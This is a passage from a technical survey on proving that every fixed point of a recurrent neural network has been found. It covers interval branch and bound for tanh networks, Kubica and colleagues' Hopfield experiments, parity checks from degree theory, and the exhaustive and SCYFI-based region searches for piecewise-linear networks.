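Its fold experiment shows that certifying one solution does not rule out others. Starting from x = −0.8, Borisevich followed the curve through both folds until the input reached −0.51 for the last time, and arrived at x ≈ 0.788. A simpler method, which moved the input steadily to −0.51, arrived at x ≈ −0.986, also with a residual of essentially zero. Both are true fixed points for the same input, as is a third near 0.607, which the first method passed between the folds.

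## Proving that no fixed point was missed by branch and bound

The three certified squares of the two-unit network leave about four fifths of [−1, 1]² unexamined. To prove that there is no fourth fixed point, a program must rule one out everywhere in the remainder. Branch and bound does this by cutting the region into smaller and smaller boxes until each provably contains either no fixed point or exactly one.

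### A region that contains every fixed point

The search must start from a bounded region that is certain to contain every fixed point, and such a region often follows from the architecture. The cube (−1, 1)ⁿ works for a tanh network. It also works for a GRU, because at a fixed point the state equals the candidate state, which is a value of tanh.

When a network's fixed points satisfy u = W tanh(u) + b, each uᵢ differs from bᵢ by less than Σⱼ|Wᵢⱼ|. The fixed points of Yamaguti and Nakamura's rhythm networks satisfy this equation. The small fraction by which their units move at each step cancels from the fixed-point equation, so it does not affect the search region.

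An LSTM carries two lists of numbers, a cell state c and an output h. One step replaces c with fc + ig and then h with o tanh(c). The gates f, i and o lie between 0 and 1, g lies between −1 and 1, and all four depend on h. At a fixed point, c = ig/(1 − f). If s is the input to the forget gate f, then 1/(1 − f) = 1 + eˢ. Every output lies between −1 and 1, so s is at most B, the gate's offset plus the sum of the absolute values of its recurrent weights. Therefore |c| < 1 + eᴮ. This bound is easy to compute but grows quickly with B, from about 21 at B = 3 to about 22,000 at B = 10. Substituting the formula for c into the second equation gives h = o tanh(ig(1 + eˢ)), whose only unknown is h, so the program can again search only (−1, 1)ⁿ.

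The ReLU activation does not by itself bound a network's fixed points. If the largest row sum w of |Wᵢⱼ| is below 1, then every fixed point of x = max(0, Wx + b) has entries no larger than ‖b‖/(1 − w), where ‖b‖ is the largest absolute offset. Without this or another bound, branch and bound can only list the fixed points inside a box the analyst chose.

A program can often shrink the starting region before dividing it. *Global analysis of regulatory network dynamics* (2022) does this for models of gene regulation, starting from a box that encloses all equilibria and repeatedly computing a tighter one. For the two-unit network, evaluating F over [−1, 1]² gives [−0.906, 0.906]², and repeated evaluation shrinks the square toward [−a, a]², where a ≈ 0.85856. The square cannot shrink further because its corners (a, a) and (−a, −a) are fixed points.

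### The algorithm and its proof

The program keeps three lists: boxes to examine, certified boxes and undecided boxes. At the start, the first list contains the whole region and the others are empty. The program then repeats these steps until the first list is empty:

1. Take a box X from the first list.
2. If a test proves that X contains no fixed point, discard X.
3. If a test proves that X contains exactly one, move X to the certified list.
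4. If neither test succeeds and X is narrower than a chosen width, move X to the undecided list.
5. Otherwise, cut X in two and put both halves back on the first list.

Each fixed point in the starting region is always in a box on one of the three lists. This holds at the start, and every step preserves it. Step 2 removes only boxes without fixed points, steps 3 and 4 move a box from one list to another, and in step 5 the two halves together cover X. The halves must share the face along which the program cut X, or a fixed point between them could be missed. The program stops because it can halve a box only finitely often before the box is narrower than the chosen width.

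If the program stops with no undecided boxes left, every fixed point lies in a certified box, so none was missed. Each certified box contains exactly one fixed point. If two certified boxes overlap, they could contain the same one, so the program compares the smaller enclosures that the interval tests return.

If undecided boxes remain, the program has proved only that any further fixed points lie in those boxes. Each undecided box may contain no fixed points, one, or several.

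If every fixed point in the region is nondegenerate, the analyst can always empty the undecided list by choosing a small enough width, given enough precision and one precaution. Away from the fixed points, the residual's size stays above some positive bound, so interval evaluation excludes all sufficiently small boxes. Around each fixed point, the Krawczyk test succeeds on some box of positive size.

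The Krawczyk test can prove that a box contains exactly one fixed point only if the point lies in the box's interior. Suppose the origin is a fixed point and a program halves [−1, 1]² in both directions. The origin is then a corner of four boxes, and it remains a corner however often the program halves them, so the boxes that touch it stay undecided. Testing a slightly larger box around each small one solves this problem. de Almeida Ayres and de Figueiredo (2020), in *Interval Methods for Fixed and Periodic Points*, use such inflation near attracting points and note that it also helps prevent clusters of boxes around a single solution.

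### Discarding and shrinking boxes

The test that requires the least computation is interval evaluation of the residual. In the two-unit network, one evaluation removes the box [0.2, 0.4] × [−0.9, −0.5], because x₁ − tanh(1.5x₂) lies in [0.8351, 1.2741] there, so it cannot be zero.

The same test can shrink boxes it doesn't remove. Any fixed point in X also lies in F(X), so the program can replace X with the overlap of X and F(X), or discard X if the two don't overlap. An operation that shrinks a box without losing a solution is called a contractor. De Almeida Ayres and de Figueiredo use this one in their search and split a box only when the overlap is more than half as wide as the box. Once they prove that F maps a box into itself and contracts it, they switch to ordinary iteration, which is faster, and certify a small box around the result. They tested the method on periodic points of quadratic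 maps of the plane, with periods up to 8.

Near an attracting fixed point, F(X) is usually smaller than X. Near a repelling one, F(X) usually contains X, so intersecting the two leaves X unchanged and the boxes shrink only through cutting. The method then accepts boxes below the chosen width without proving that they contain a fixed point. For a completeness proof, such boxes count as undecided.

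Solving the equations backward helps at repelling points. In the two-unit network, x₁ = tanh(1.5x₂) implies x₂ = artanh(x₁)/1.5, where artanh is the inverse of tanh. If x₁ lies in [−0.3, 0.3], then x₂ must lie in [−0.207, 0.207], and the other equation shrinks x₁ in the same way. By contrast, evaluating F over [−0.3, 0.3]² gives no reduction. In a network with many connections, the backward step for one coordinate subtracts the intervals of all the other units, and on a large box their sum is usually too wide for the step to help.

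The interval Newton and Krawczyk operators are contractors too, and near a nondegenerate fixed point they shrink a box much faster than halving it would. On large boxes, the Jacobian varies so much that they usually don't shrink the box at all, so solvers first run tests that take less computation.

De Weerdt, Chu and Mulder (2009) met the same difficulties in a related problem, searching for every input that optimizes the output of a network with fixed weights. In *Neural Network Output Optimization Using Interval Analysis*, they name overestimation from repeated variables and the high computing load as the major drawbacks of interval analysis.

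### A complete run on two units

The whole proof for the two-unit network takes nine boxes if each side of [−1, 1]² is cut at −0.4 and 0.4.

One evaluation is enough to rule out a fixed point in each of the two corner boxes where x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs. For example, when x₁ is in [0.4, 1] and x₂ is in [−1, −0.4], x₁ − tanh(1.5x₂) is at least 0.937, so it cannot be zero.

In each of the four boxes along the sides, one coordinate lies in [−0.4, 0.4] and the other is at least 0.4 in absolute value. At a fixed point, the coordinate in [−0.4, 0.4] would equal tanh of 1.5 times the other, so its absolute value would be at least 0.537. That is outside the interval, so these boxes contain no fixed point. One of them includes the box excluded above.

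The Krawczyk test has already shown that the origin is the only fixed point in the center box, [−0.4, 0.4]². On the corner box [0.4, 1]², the entries of the Jacobian reach 1.07, so F may not be a contraction there. But every fixed point in this box also lies in F([0.4, 1]²), which is inside [0.537, 0.906]². F maps this smaller square into itself, and the nonzero entries of the Jacobian are at most 0.833 there, so the corner box contains exactly one fixed point. By symmetry, so does the opposite corner box.

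The search has discarded six boxes and certified three, and none is undecided. The network therefore has exactly three fixed points, as the proof by hand showed.

### How narrow the boxes must become

The false positive of the speed search, F(x) = tanh(1.5x) − 0.13837, is a harder case. Near x = 0.439 the residual x − F(x) falls to 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ without reaching zero. Plain evaluation excludes an interval [l, u] of positive states exactly when F(u) < l, meaning one step of the network moves the right end past the left end. Near 0.439, it can therefore exclude only intervals up to about 6 × 10⁻⁶ wide. Excluding the whole range from 0.6 down to 0.3 takes about 1,400 intervals, which is also the number of steps the state takes to drift across it.

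The mean value form does far better. It bounds the residual over X by

G(m) + G'(X)(X − m),

where m is the midpoint. The slope of G is close to zero around 0.439, so the second term is tiny, and an interval centered there can be about 4 × 10⁻³ wide. About 15 intervals then cover all of [0, 1]. Every fixed point of this unit lies below 1, so these few evaluations prove that none is positive.

If the offset is set to its critical value, about 0.1383643, there is a degenerate fixed point at 0.439 and no method of this kind can finish. Near that point, the residual grows only with the square of the distance from it, while the overestimation of plain evaluation is proportional to the width of the interval. Plain evaluation therefore leaves about 215 undecided intervals around the point at width 10⁻⁴, and about 2,150 at width 10⁻⁶. This increase in the number of undecided intervals is called clustering,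 and it occurs even though together they cover less of the line. The mean value form leaves only two or three intervals at any width, but it never eliminates all of them.

Clusters also form around nondegenerate fixed points when the program uses plain evaluation alone. The number of boxes per coordinate stays about the same as the boxes shrink, but it multiplies across coordinates, so three per coordinate make 9 boxes for two units and more than 500,000 for 12. Certifying a larger box around the fixed point settles the whole cluster at once. This does not work for an exact line of fixed points, because every box that meets the line must remain, and the number of these boxes doubles each time their width is halved.

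### Hopfield-like networks with up to 12 units

Kubica, Hoser and Wiliński (2020), in *Interval methods for seeking fixed points of recurrent neural networks*, ran this kind of search on Hopfield-like networks, which store patterns as fixed points. Each unit connects to every other unit but not to itself, and the units have no offsets. The activation function is 2/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) − 1, which equals tanh(t/2).

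The weights of these networks come from the Hebb rule, not from gradient descent. For each stored pattern, the rule multiplies the values of units i and j, and the weight between the two units is the sum of these products over all patterns. The first pattern is 1 for every unit. The second is 1 for half of the units and −1 for the other half, and the third is −1 for two units and 1 for the rest.

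The solver HIBA_USNE first excludes some regions around sample points and then applies branch and bound. On larger boxes it uses a Newton operator that works on one coordinate at a time, and on smaller ones it uses the preconditioned Gauss-Seidel form. It returns "verified" boxes, in which it has proved that a solution exists, and "possible" boxes, which are too small to split again but remain undecided.

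| Units | Patterns | Verified boxes | Possible boxes | Bisections | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 37 | under 1 s |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 29,210 | 1 s |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 117 | under 1 s |
| 8 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 41,899 | 2 s |
| 12 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 245,816,596 | 12,107 s |

According to the abstract, interval methods can precisely localize all stationary points of the network. The boxes do enclose every fixed point in all five cases, but only the network with eight units and three patterns ended without a possible box. In the other four cases, the list of fixed points remains unproved because of the possible boxes. The largest network took almost three and a half hours on 24 threads, and three of its nine boxes were still undecided.

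The cases with one pattern are simple enough to check by hand. Let S be the sum of all coordinates of a fixed point. Each unit receives S − xᵢ, so xᵢ = tanh((S − xᵢ)/2), or

artanh(xᵢ) + xᵢ/2 = S/2.

The left side increases with xᵢ, so all coordinates are equal, and their common value satisfies x = tanh((n − 1)x/2). For four units this is x = tanh(1.5x), the equation of the two-unit network, and every coordinate of the verified box lies between 0.858559 and 0.858560. The equation has three solutions for four units and for eight, so all three boxes in each case correspond to true fixed points, including the one the solver had left undecided for four units and the two for eight.

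The complete case also shows why an analyst might want a complete list. Suppose the −1s are at the end of the second and third patterns, so that the third is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1). The equations again reduce to a few unknowns and have exactly five solutions, matching the solver's count. Two are attracting and lie close to the third pattern and its negative. The others are the origin and two saddles. At the saddles, the first four units are 0 and the last four are all about 0.986 or all about −0.986. The complete list proves that the network has no fixed point near the first or second pattern, and so failed to store them, which a numerical search could not prove.

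Kubica and colleagues also tried the reverse problem, treating the weights as unknowns and the fixed points as given. The solver showed immediately that no weights can make a pattern of exact ±1 values a fixed point, because the activation function never reaches ±1. But when they looked for weights that give a four-unit network a fixed point with every coordinate equal to 0.858, they had to stop the program after three hours. That problem has 12 unknown weights and only four equations, so its solutions are not isolated points that a program could list.

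### A check by counting signs

The earlier counts of fixed points relied on a result with a short proof. If a tanh network has only nondegenerate fixed points, the signs of det(I − J) at those points add up to 1, where J is the Jacobian of F at each point. The number of fixed points is therefore odd.

This follows from tracking the zeros of x − tF(x) as t increases from 0 to 1. On the surface of the cube [−1, 1]ⁿ, some coordinate of x is 1 or −1, while every coordinate of tF(x) is strictly between −1 and 1, so no zero can cross the surface. Inside the cube, zeros can appear or vanish only in ways that leave the sum of their signs unchanged, typically as pairs with opposite signs. This invariance is the central fact of degree theory. At t = 0 the function is x, whose only zero is the origin, with sign +1. The sum is therefore still 1 at t = 1, where the zeros are the network's fixed points.

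The sign is −1 if an odd number of real eigenvalues of J exceed 1, and +1 otherwise. It takes very little computation for a certified fixed point, because the Krawczyk test has already shown that I − J is invertible throughout the box, so the sign is the same at every state in it.

In the two-unit network, det(I − J) is −1.25 at the origin and about 0.845 at each of the other two fixed points. If a list omits only the origin, the signs of its determinants sum to 2 instead of 1, which shows that a fixed point is missing. But a list containing only (a, a) has the correct sum of 1, even though it omits two fixed points.

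Numerical methods can produce incomplete lists that pass the check. In the earlier example of a directional fiber with a closed loop, two of the four missed fixed points have positive signs and two have negative signs, so the five found points pass the check.

For the Hopfield-like network with four units and three patterns, the parity check shows that the four possible boxes cannot each contain a separate fixed point if every fixed point is nondegenerate. The number of fixed points depends on which units have the value −1. If the second and third patterns are equal or opposite, the network has three fixed points: the origin and two close to the second pattern and its negative. Otherwise, the origin is the only one. All of these fixed points are nondegenerate, so at least one of the four boxes must be empty or share its fixed point with a neighbor. In the other four cases, the verified and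 possible boxes add up to 3, 3, 5 and 9, which the parity check allows.

The theorem also limits the number of memories relative to the number of unstable fixed points. An attracting fixed point always has sign +1, so a network with eight of them must have at least seven fixed points with sign −1, all unstable.

The count proves that there is only one fixed point if det(I − J) is positive at every state in the cube, because every sign is then +1. *Complexity and dynamics of partially symmetric random neural networks* (Sherf, Tang and colleagues, 2025) bounds the eigenvalues of the Jacobian in this way to prove that the origin is the only fixed point in large random networks with weak enough coupling.

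Threshold-linear networks, whose units are ReLUs, satisfy the same rule, as *Fixed points of competitive threshold-linear networks* (2018) explains. In these networks, each set of active units has at most one fixed point. *Predicting neural network dynamics via graphical analysis* (2018) uses this to skip checking the full set once every smaller set has been checked, because the full set has a fixed point exactly when an even number of the smaller sets do. A tanh network has no such finite list of candidates, so the rule can show that a fixed point was missed but cannot prove that none was.

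### How the work grows with the number of units

In Kubica and colleagues' experiments with three patterns, the number of bisections grew almost 6,000-fold from eight units to 12, or about ninefold for each added unit. If that rate held, 16 units would take more than two years on the same machine, and a machine 100 times as fast could handle only about two more units in the same time. The rate is uncertain, because it comes from only two networks. Kubica and colleagues attribute the growth partly to the dense connections, and they expect that layered networks, which are sparser, may scale better.

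Dense connections make boxes harder to exclude because they widen the intervals. In a box of half-width r, the interval for a unit's input has half-width r times the sum of the absolute values of the unit's weights. For the 1,000-unit random network discussed earlier, that sum is about 40. Until r is well below 1/40, most input intervals are so wide that they barely restrict the tanh values, and few boxes can be excluded. But halving every coordinate once produces 2ⁿ boxes for n units, about a million for 20 units and 10³⁰ for 100.

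Better tests cannot remove another limit, which is that the list itself may be too long. *Topological and Dynamical Complexity of Random Neural Networks* (2012) estimated the rate of the exponential growth mentioned earlier, for random networks just above the threshold where the origin becomes unstable. Sherf and colleagues extended the estimate to networks in which the two weights between a pair of units are correlated. For independent weights with standard deviation g/√n, their exponent is

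c = 1/(2g²) − 1/2 + log g,

and the expected number of fixed points grows roughly as eᶜⁿ for g slightly above 1. At g = 1.1 this is about 5,000 for 1,000 units and 3 × 10¹⁸ for 5,000. If the paired weights tend to have opposite signs, the number grows faster still at the same distance from the threshold.

A few exceptional networks may dominate the expected number of fixed points, so Yang, La Camera and Mongillo (2025), in *On the relationship between equilibria and dynamics in large, random neuronal networks*, also calculated the typical number for random networks with ReLU units. The typical number grows exponentially too once the weights vary enough, and all the fixed points are then saddles. Their numerical searches agreed well with the theory but were feasible only up to about 200 units. The fixed points were strongly correlated and occupied a small part of the state space. This could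 guide a search, but a proof that none was missed would still have to rule out fixed points in the rest of the space. According to Stubenrauch, Keup and Kurth (2025), in *Fixed point geometry in chaotic neural networks*, even the location of the fixed points is unknown in high-dimensional systems.

If W has low rank R and is written as W = PQᵀ, the program can search for solutions of z = Qᵀ tanh(Pz + b), where the r-th coordinate of z is smaller in magnitude than Σᵢ|Qᵢᵣ|. The number of boxes then depends mainly on R, and the number of units mostly affects how long each evaluation takes. Plain evaluation overestimates badly in this form, so the mean value form or the Krawczyk operator is worth the extra computation from an early stage.

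The Hopfield-like networks allow a similar reduction, although their weight matrices need not have low rank. With N patterns, let zₖ be the sum of all coordinates of x, each multiplied by the unit's value in pattern k. By the same calculation as for one pattern,

artanh(xᵢ) + (N/2)xᵢ = ½ Σₖ pᵢₖzₖ,

where pᵢₖ is the value of unit i in pattern k. The left side is increasing, so the N numbers zₖ determine every xᵢ. The network with 12 units and three patterns, which took 246 million bisections in 12 dimensions, is thus a problem with three unknowns.

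Trained matrices are usually only close to low rank, but the exclusion step can allow for that. Write W = PQᵀ + E and let eᵢ be the sum of the absolute entries in row i of the remainder E. Every fixed point x of a tanh network then satisfies

z ∈ Qᵀ tanh(Pz + b + [−e, e]), where z = Qᵀx.

A box of values of z that fails this condition contains no fixed point of the full network, so the program can discard it and apply the n-dimensional Krawczyk test to the remaining boxes. If E is too large, the widened intervals exclude very few boxes and the advantage disappears.

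There appears to be no published proof that lists every fixed point of a tanh or other sigmoid network trained by gradient descent, although one that uses another term, such as "steady states", could have been missed. The gap is unsurprising given size alone, since the trained networks in the earlier sections mostly have between 16 and 1,000 units. The sentiment classifiers among them also have nearly degenerate lines of slow points, where boxes would cluster. Katz and Reggia wrote in 2016 that they knew of no method for "efficiently and precisely locating all fixed points of an arbitrary network". Branch and bound can locate them precisely, but not efficiently. A trained network with fewer than about ten units, or one trained with a weight matrix of rank two or three, looks small enough for a complete proof with existing solvers.

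## Listing every fixed point of a piecewise-linear network

Unlike a tanh unit, a ReLU unit is linear everywhere except at the point where it switches between off and on. Away from these switches, a ReLU network is linear with an offset, so linear algebra gives its fixed points directly. This is enough to list every fixed point of some trained networks with more than a hundred units.

### One linear system for each region

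Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, work with the piecewise-linear recurrent neural network (PLRNN). Researchers fit PLRNNs to recorded time series so that they can study the network in place of the system that produced the data. The update map is

F(x) = Ax + W max(x, 0) + h,

where A is a diagonal matrix, W has zeros on its diagonal, h is a list of offsets, and max(x, 0) replaces every negative coordinate with 0.

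Call a unit on if its coordinate is positive and off otherwise. With n units there are 2ⁿ on-off patterns, and the states that share a pattern form a region. Inside a region, max(x, 0) equals Dx, where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. The fixed-point equation there becomes

(I − A − WD) x = h.

If the matrix on the left is invertible, this system has exactly one solution. The solution is a fixed point of the network if its signs match the region's pattern. Otherwise, it lies in another region, where a different equation applies, and is only a virtual fixed point.

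Every state belongs to exactly one region, so a program that solves all 2ⁿ systems and keeps each solution that lies in its own region finds every fixed point, provided that all the matrices are invertible. Unlike branch and bound, it doesn't need a bounded search area, because each system applies throughout its region, even if the region is unbounded.

For a small example, take two units with both entries of A equal to 0.5, both off-diagonal weights equal to −1 and both offsets equal to 1. The fixed-point equations simplify to

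x₁ = 2 − 2 max(x₂, 0), x₂ = 2 − 2 max(x₁, 0).

| Units that are on | Solution | Result |
|---|---|---|
| both | (2/3, 2/3) | fixed point |
| first only | (2, −2) | fixed point |
| second only | (−2, 2) | fixed point |
| neither | (2, 2) | virtual |

The network has exactly three fixed points. In the region where both units are on, the Jacobian A + WD has eigenvalues 1.5 and −0.5, so the fixed point there, (2/3, 2/3), is a saddle. The other two fixed points are attracting because both eigenvalues at each are 0.5. The units inhibit each other, and at each attracting point one unit is on and keeps the other off by inhibiting it.

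For 20 units there are 1,048,576 systems to solve, each taking about 5,000 arithmetic operations, and an ordinary computer can solve them all in seconds. For 40 units there are about 10¹² systems, which would take nearly two months at ten billion operations per second. Each additional unit more than doubles the time. Enumeration is still far better than branch and bound on smooth networks. A 12-unit PLRNN has only 4,096 regions, while Kubica and colleagues' 12-unit search took 246 million bisections.

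### Regions without a unique solution

If a region's matrix is singular, its system has either no solution or infinitely many. Changing both weights in the example from −1 to −0.5 makes the matrix singular in the region where both units are on. Both equations there become x₁ + x₂ = 2, so every state on the segment from (2, 0) to (0, 2) is a fixed point. If the second offset also changes from 1 to 1.1, the second equation becomes x₁ + x₂ = 2.2, which contradicts the first. The segment of fixed points disappears, and the network's only fixed point is (−0.2, 2.2).

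A program that skips singular regions can therefore miss a whole line of fixed points. To complete the list, it has to determine whether the singular system has solutions and, if so, which of them lie inside the region. Linear programming can do this because the conditions are all linear equations and inequalities. Unlike the interval tests, this method can handle an exact line of fixed points, and it returns the line itself.

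Near a singular matrix, a fixed point can also escape to infinity. Suppose both weights in the example equal a positive number w. For w below 0.5, the only fixed point has both coordinates equal to 1/(0.5 − w). At w = 0.49 it is (100, 100). At w = 0.51 the same formula gives (−100, −100), which is virtual, so the network has no fixed point and its state grows without limit. Eisenmann and colleagues call this event a degenerate transcritical bifurcation. They proved that if a stable fixed point undergoes one during training, the gradient of the training loss tends to infinity.

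### SCYFI

When a network has too many regions to solve one by one, an analyst can try to visit only the promising ones. Eisenmann and colleagues developed an algorithm for this called SCYFI, short for "Searcher for Cycles and Fixed points". For fixed points it works as follows:

1. Choose a region at random and solve its linear system.
2. If the signs of the solution match the region, record a fixed point.
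3. If they don't, move to the region that contains the virtual fixed point and solve the system there.
4. After a set number of moves without a new fixed point, start again from another random region.

The program stops after a set number of consecutive starts that find nothing new. The same procedure finds longer cycles if it chooses one region for each step of the cycle.

In the two-unit example, suppose SCYFI starts in the region where both units are off. The solution of that region's linear system is (2, 2), where both units are on. SCYFI moves to that region, obtains (2/3, 2/3), and records it because the signs match. A start in either region with one unit on finds that region's attracting fixed point immediately. Half of all random starts therefore end at the saddle (2/3, 2/3), and a quarter end at each attracting point. Finding all three takes 6.3 starts on average, and after ten starts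 the chance that at least one is missing is still 11%. Solving the linear systems of all four regions is certain to find all three.

A run can also cycle between regions without reaching a fixed point, as Eisenmann and colleagues acknowledge. If the first offset in the example is 3 instead of 1, the network has one fixed point, (6, −10). With both units on, the solution is (−2/3, 10/3), so SCYFI moves to the region where only the second unit is on. The solution there is (2, 2), so SCYFI returns to the region where both are on. A run that starts with both units off gets (6, 2) and enters the same loop. SCYFI therefore finds the fixed point only when it starts in the region where only the first unit is on, which happens in one start out of four.

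Ten independent copies of this pair form a 20-unit network with 1,048,576 regions and one fixed point. SCYFI finds it only if all ten pairs start in the right region, so each start has a one in 1,048,576 chance of success, the same as picking a region at random.

These weights are a worst case and don't indicate how SCYFI performs on trained networks, but they show that any proof that it is fast needs assumptions about the weights.

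### Tests of SCYFI

For two-unit networks with a single border between regions, Eisenmann and colleagues derived formulas by hand for where fixed points and short cycles exist and are stable. SCYFI's results matched these formulas across a grid of weights. For large networks, they had no complete lists to compare with, so they measured how many regions SCYFI visits before it finds one particular fixed point.

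For most of these tests, they chose a state in advance and adjusted random weights until it became a fixed point. In one group of networks, the weight matrices were about as large as those of trained networks, judging by a comparison with 361 trained PLRNNs, and the number of regions visited grew roughly with the square of the number of units. In another group, with smaller random weights and a stable fixed point, it grew only about as fast as the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of units. A random search that never repeats a region would have to inspect half of the 2ⁿ regions on average.

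These results are about finding one fixed point. The constructed networks generally had several, and the test did not measure how long SCYFI takes to find them all. In the group with smaller weights, the number of starts was chosen to make SCYFI succeed in at least 50 of 75 runs, so up to a third could miss the target.

Another experiment helps to explain the speed. In ten networks with 10 units each, runs started in many different regions converged within a few moves to the same small set of regions. This makes the search efficient if those regions contain all the fixed points. But if few other regions lead to a fixed point's region, as in the example with the offset of 3, most runs converge to other regions.

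Eisenmann and colleagues also proved that SCYFI is fast for two families of networks, in both of which the norms of A and W add up to less than 1. Since max(x, 0) never increases the distance between two states, the update map of such a network is a contraction and has exactly one fixed point. Running the network forward from any state leads to that point, so the proof covers only networks that don't need a search.

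The largest practical test involved a network trained on the membrane voltage of a rodent cortical neuron. The state has six coordinates, and a hidden layer of 20 ReLU units gives 2²⁰ on-off patterns. SCYFI found several fixed points and cycles in the trained network, including a stable 39-state cycle that corresponds to the neuron's spiking. Eisenmann and colleagues also ran SCYFI at successive training steps around a sudden jump in the loss. Just before the jump, the network's output resembled the recorded voltage. Then a degenerate transcritical bifurcation occurred and the states diverged to minus infinity.

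### Random restarts and proof

With unlimited restarts, SCYFI almost surely finds every isolated fixed point, because the random choice eventually lands in every region. "Almost surely" means with probability 1 in the limit. After r starts, the probability that SCYFI has never started in a given region is

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)ʳ.

For 2²⁰ regions, the probability of missing a given region falls to 1% after about 4.8 million starts. Covering all regions with 99% probability takes about 19 million starts. Eisenmann and colleagues state that the formula gives the number of starts needed to cover all regions with the desired probability, but it applies only to one given region.

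An exhaustive search of the same network solves 1,048,576 systems and leaves no uncertainty. Every start of SCYFI solves at least one system, so reaching its probabilistic guarantee takes more computation than a proof. SCYFI is useful because it often finds fixed points long before the guarantee applies, but at that stage nothing shows that the list is complete. A program could combine the two approaches by recording each region it solves and continuing until it has solved them all.

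A proof can also rule out regions in groups by using a mixed-integer program, in which each unit's on-off state is an unknown that must be 0 or 1 and all the other conditions are linear equations and inequalities. The solver fixes the states of a few units and checks whether the remaining conditions can hold. If they can't, it discards every region with that partial pattern. In the two-unit example with both offsets equal to 1, turning the first unit off gives x₂ = 2, so the second unit must be on, which rules out the region with both units off without a separate calculation. After finding a fixed point, the analyst adds a condition that excludes its region and runs the solver again. If every region has at most one fixed point, the list is complete when no solution remains.

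The usual way to write such a program requires a bound on every coordinate, and the solving time can still grow exponentially with the number of units. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which combine logical search with arithmetic, can work on the same conditions without these bounds.

### Low-rank networks reach few regions

In a low-rank network, no fixed point can lie in most of the regions. With ReLU units instead of tanh, the reduced equation for a rank-R network is

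z = Qᵀ max(Pz + b, 0),

which has only R unknowns. Unit i switches where the i-th coordinate of Pz + b is zero. If R = 2, these states form a line in the plane of z, and if R = 3 they form a plane in three-dimensional space. The program only has to consider the pieces into which n such cuts divide the R-dimensional space.

For R = 2, the pieces can be counted by adding one line at a time. The k-th line crosses the earlier ones in at most k − 1 points, which divide it into at most k segments, and each segment cuts one existing piece in two. Starting from one piece, n lines produce at most

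1 + (1 + 2 + … + n) = 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2

pieces. For 100 units this is 5,051, compared with 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, on-off patterns.

*Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* gives the general bound, which follows from a theorem of Zaslavsky. If C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r of the n units, there are at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, R)

pieces. For a fixed rank, this grows in proportion to nᴿ instead of exponentially. The paper also covers units that change slope at D thresholds instead of one, for which the term C(n, r) is multiplied by Dʳ.

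To find the pieces, the program takes every set of R units and solves for the point where all of them are exactly at their thresholds. At each such point 2ᴿ pieces meet, and the program records their patterns. For 100 units and rank 2, the whole calculation takes at most 10,001 systems of two equations, 4,950 for these crossing points and 5,051 for the fixed points. This version assumes that no two threshold lines are parallel and no three meet at one point. The paper describes these exceptions as unlikely in trained networks and gives extra steps for handling them.

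### A trained network with 17 fixed points

*Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* applies the method to a rank-2 network trained to remember which of eight angles a brief cue indicated. The network solves the task with an approximate ring attractor. Solving every linear system that could have a fixed point shows whether such a ring contains isolated fixed points or only slow points. The network has 17 fixed points, which is consistent with eight attracting points and eight saddles around the ring and one repelling point in the middle.

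The paper then reports 20 runs of SCYFI on the same network. With as many matrix inversions as the exact method needed, SCYFI generally did not find all 17 fixed points. It also failed to find all 17 fixed points of a second rank-2 network, which had 128 units. The paper suggests that this happens because random starts tend to converge to the same set of regions, which agrees with the convergence that Eisenmann and colleagues observed.

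Restricting SCYFI's random starts to the regions that the low-rank network can reach improved its results in at least some cases. But listing those regions requires solving about as many linear systems as checking every one of them for a fixed point. Compared with listing and checking them all, the restricted search therefore saves at most about half of the work, and it loses the guarantee that no fixed point was missed.

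The paper notes that SCYFI can be faster in other cases, such as networks whose weights satisfy a norm condition like the one in Eisenmann and colleagues' proof. When the norms add up to less than 1, these networks are again contractions with a single fixed point. The comparison is less settled for networks with several fixed points, because it covers two networks trained on similar tasks and SCYFI's speed depends on a network's dynamics, while the computation the exact method needs depends only on the network's size and rank.

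The exact method needs much more computation as the rank increases. The paper fitted rank-3 networks, with 512 units and two thresholds per unit, to brain recordings made with electrodes on the scalp. Such a network has at most about 178 million regions, and solving three equations for each is feasible. At rank 5, the same number of units would give up to about 9 trillion regions.

The same way of counting helps with networks that are not low-rank in this sense. The cortical-neuron network has 20 ReLU units but only six coordinates, so its 20 cuts divide a six-dimensional space into at most 60,460 regions. The rest of the 2²⁰ patterns don't correspond to any state. It is therefore easy to compute a complete list of this network's fixed points, although listing all its 39-state cycles is a much larger problem.

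### The continuous-time version

Brändle, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks*, extend the approach to networks described by differential equations. The rate of change is Ax + W max(x, 0) + h, and setting it to zero gives

(A + WD) x = −h

in each region. The test for virtual fixed points stays the same, and SCYFI needs only this change of equation. For stability, every eigenvalue of A + WD must have a negative real part.

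In these networks, only some units are ReLUs and the rest are linear. A network with P ReLUs has 2ᴾ regions. One network trained on recordings from a cortical neuron has 25 units, but only six are ReLUs, so it has 64 regions. Brändle and colleagues found a stable fixed point and a cycle that corresponds to spiking, and concluded that the network has two coexisting attractors. Solving 64 linear systems is enough to establish whether it has any other fixed points.

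Brändle and colleagues also trained 20-unit networks with ten ReLUs on the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, and used SCYFI to compare the networks' fixed points with the true ones. The training data came only from the chaotic attractor, so they regard the fixed points as something the network inferred beyond its data. A complete list is valuable here because an extra fixed point would be a real difference between the network and the Lorenz system. Producing that list requires solving 1,024 linear systems, one for each on/off pattern of the ten ReLUs. They also cite earlier work in which a few linear regions were enough to reconstruct chaotic attractors and learn cognitive tasks. An analyst who wants a provably complete list can therefore limit the number of ReLUs before training.

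Brändle and colleagues use interval arithmetic for a different purpose, to simulate the network. Their program solves the differential equation exactly within each region and uses interval methods to find the first moment at which the state crosses into the next region.

### Signs near a border

The formulas behind these lists are exact, but evaluating them in floating-point arithmetic introduces rounding errors. These errors usually shift a fixed point by only a negligible amount. But if a coordinate of the solution is very close to zero, an error can change its sign, and the program then discards a true fixed point or accepts a virtual one.

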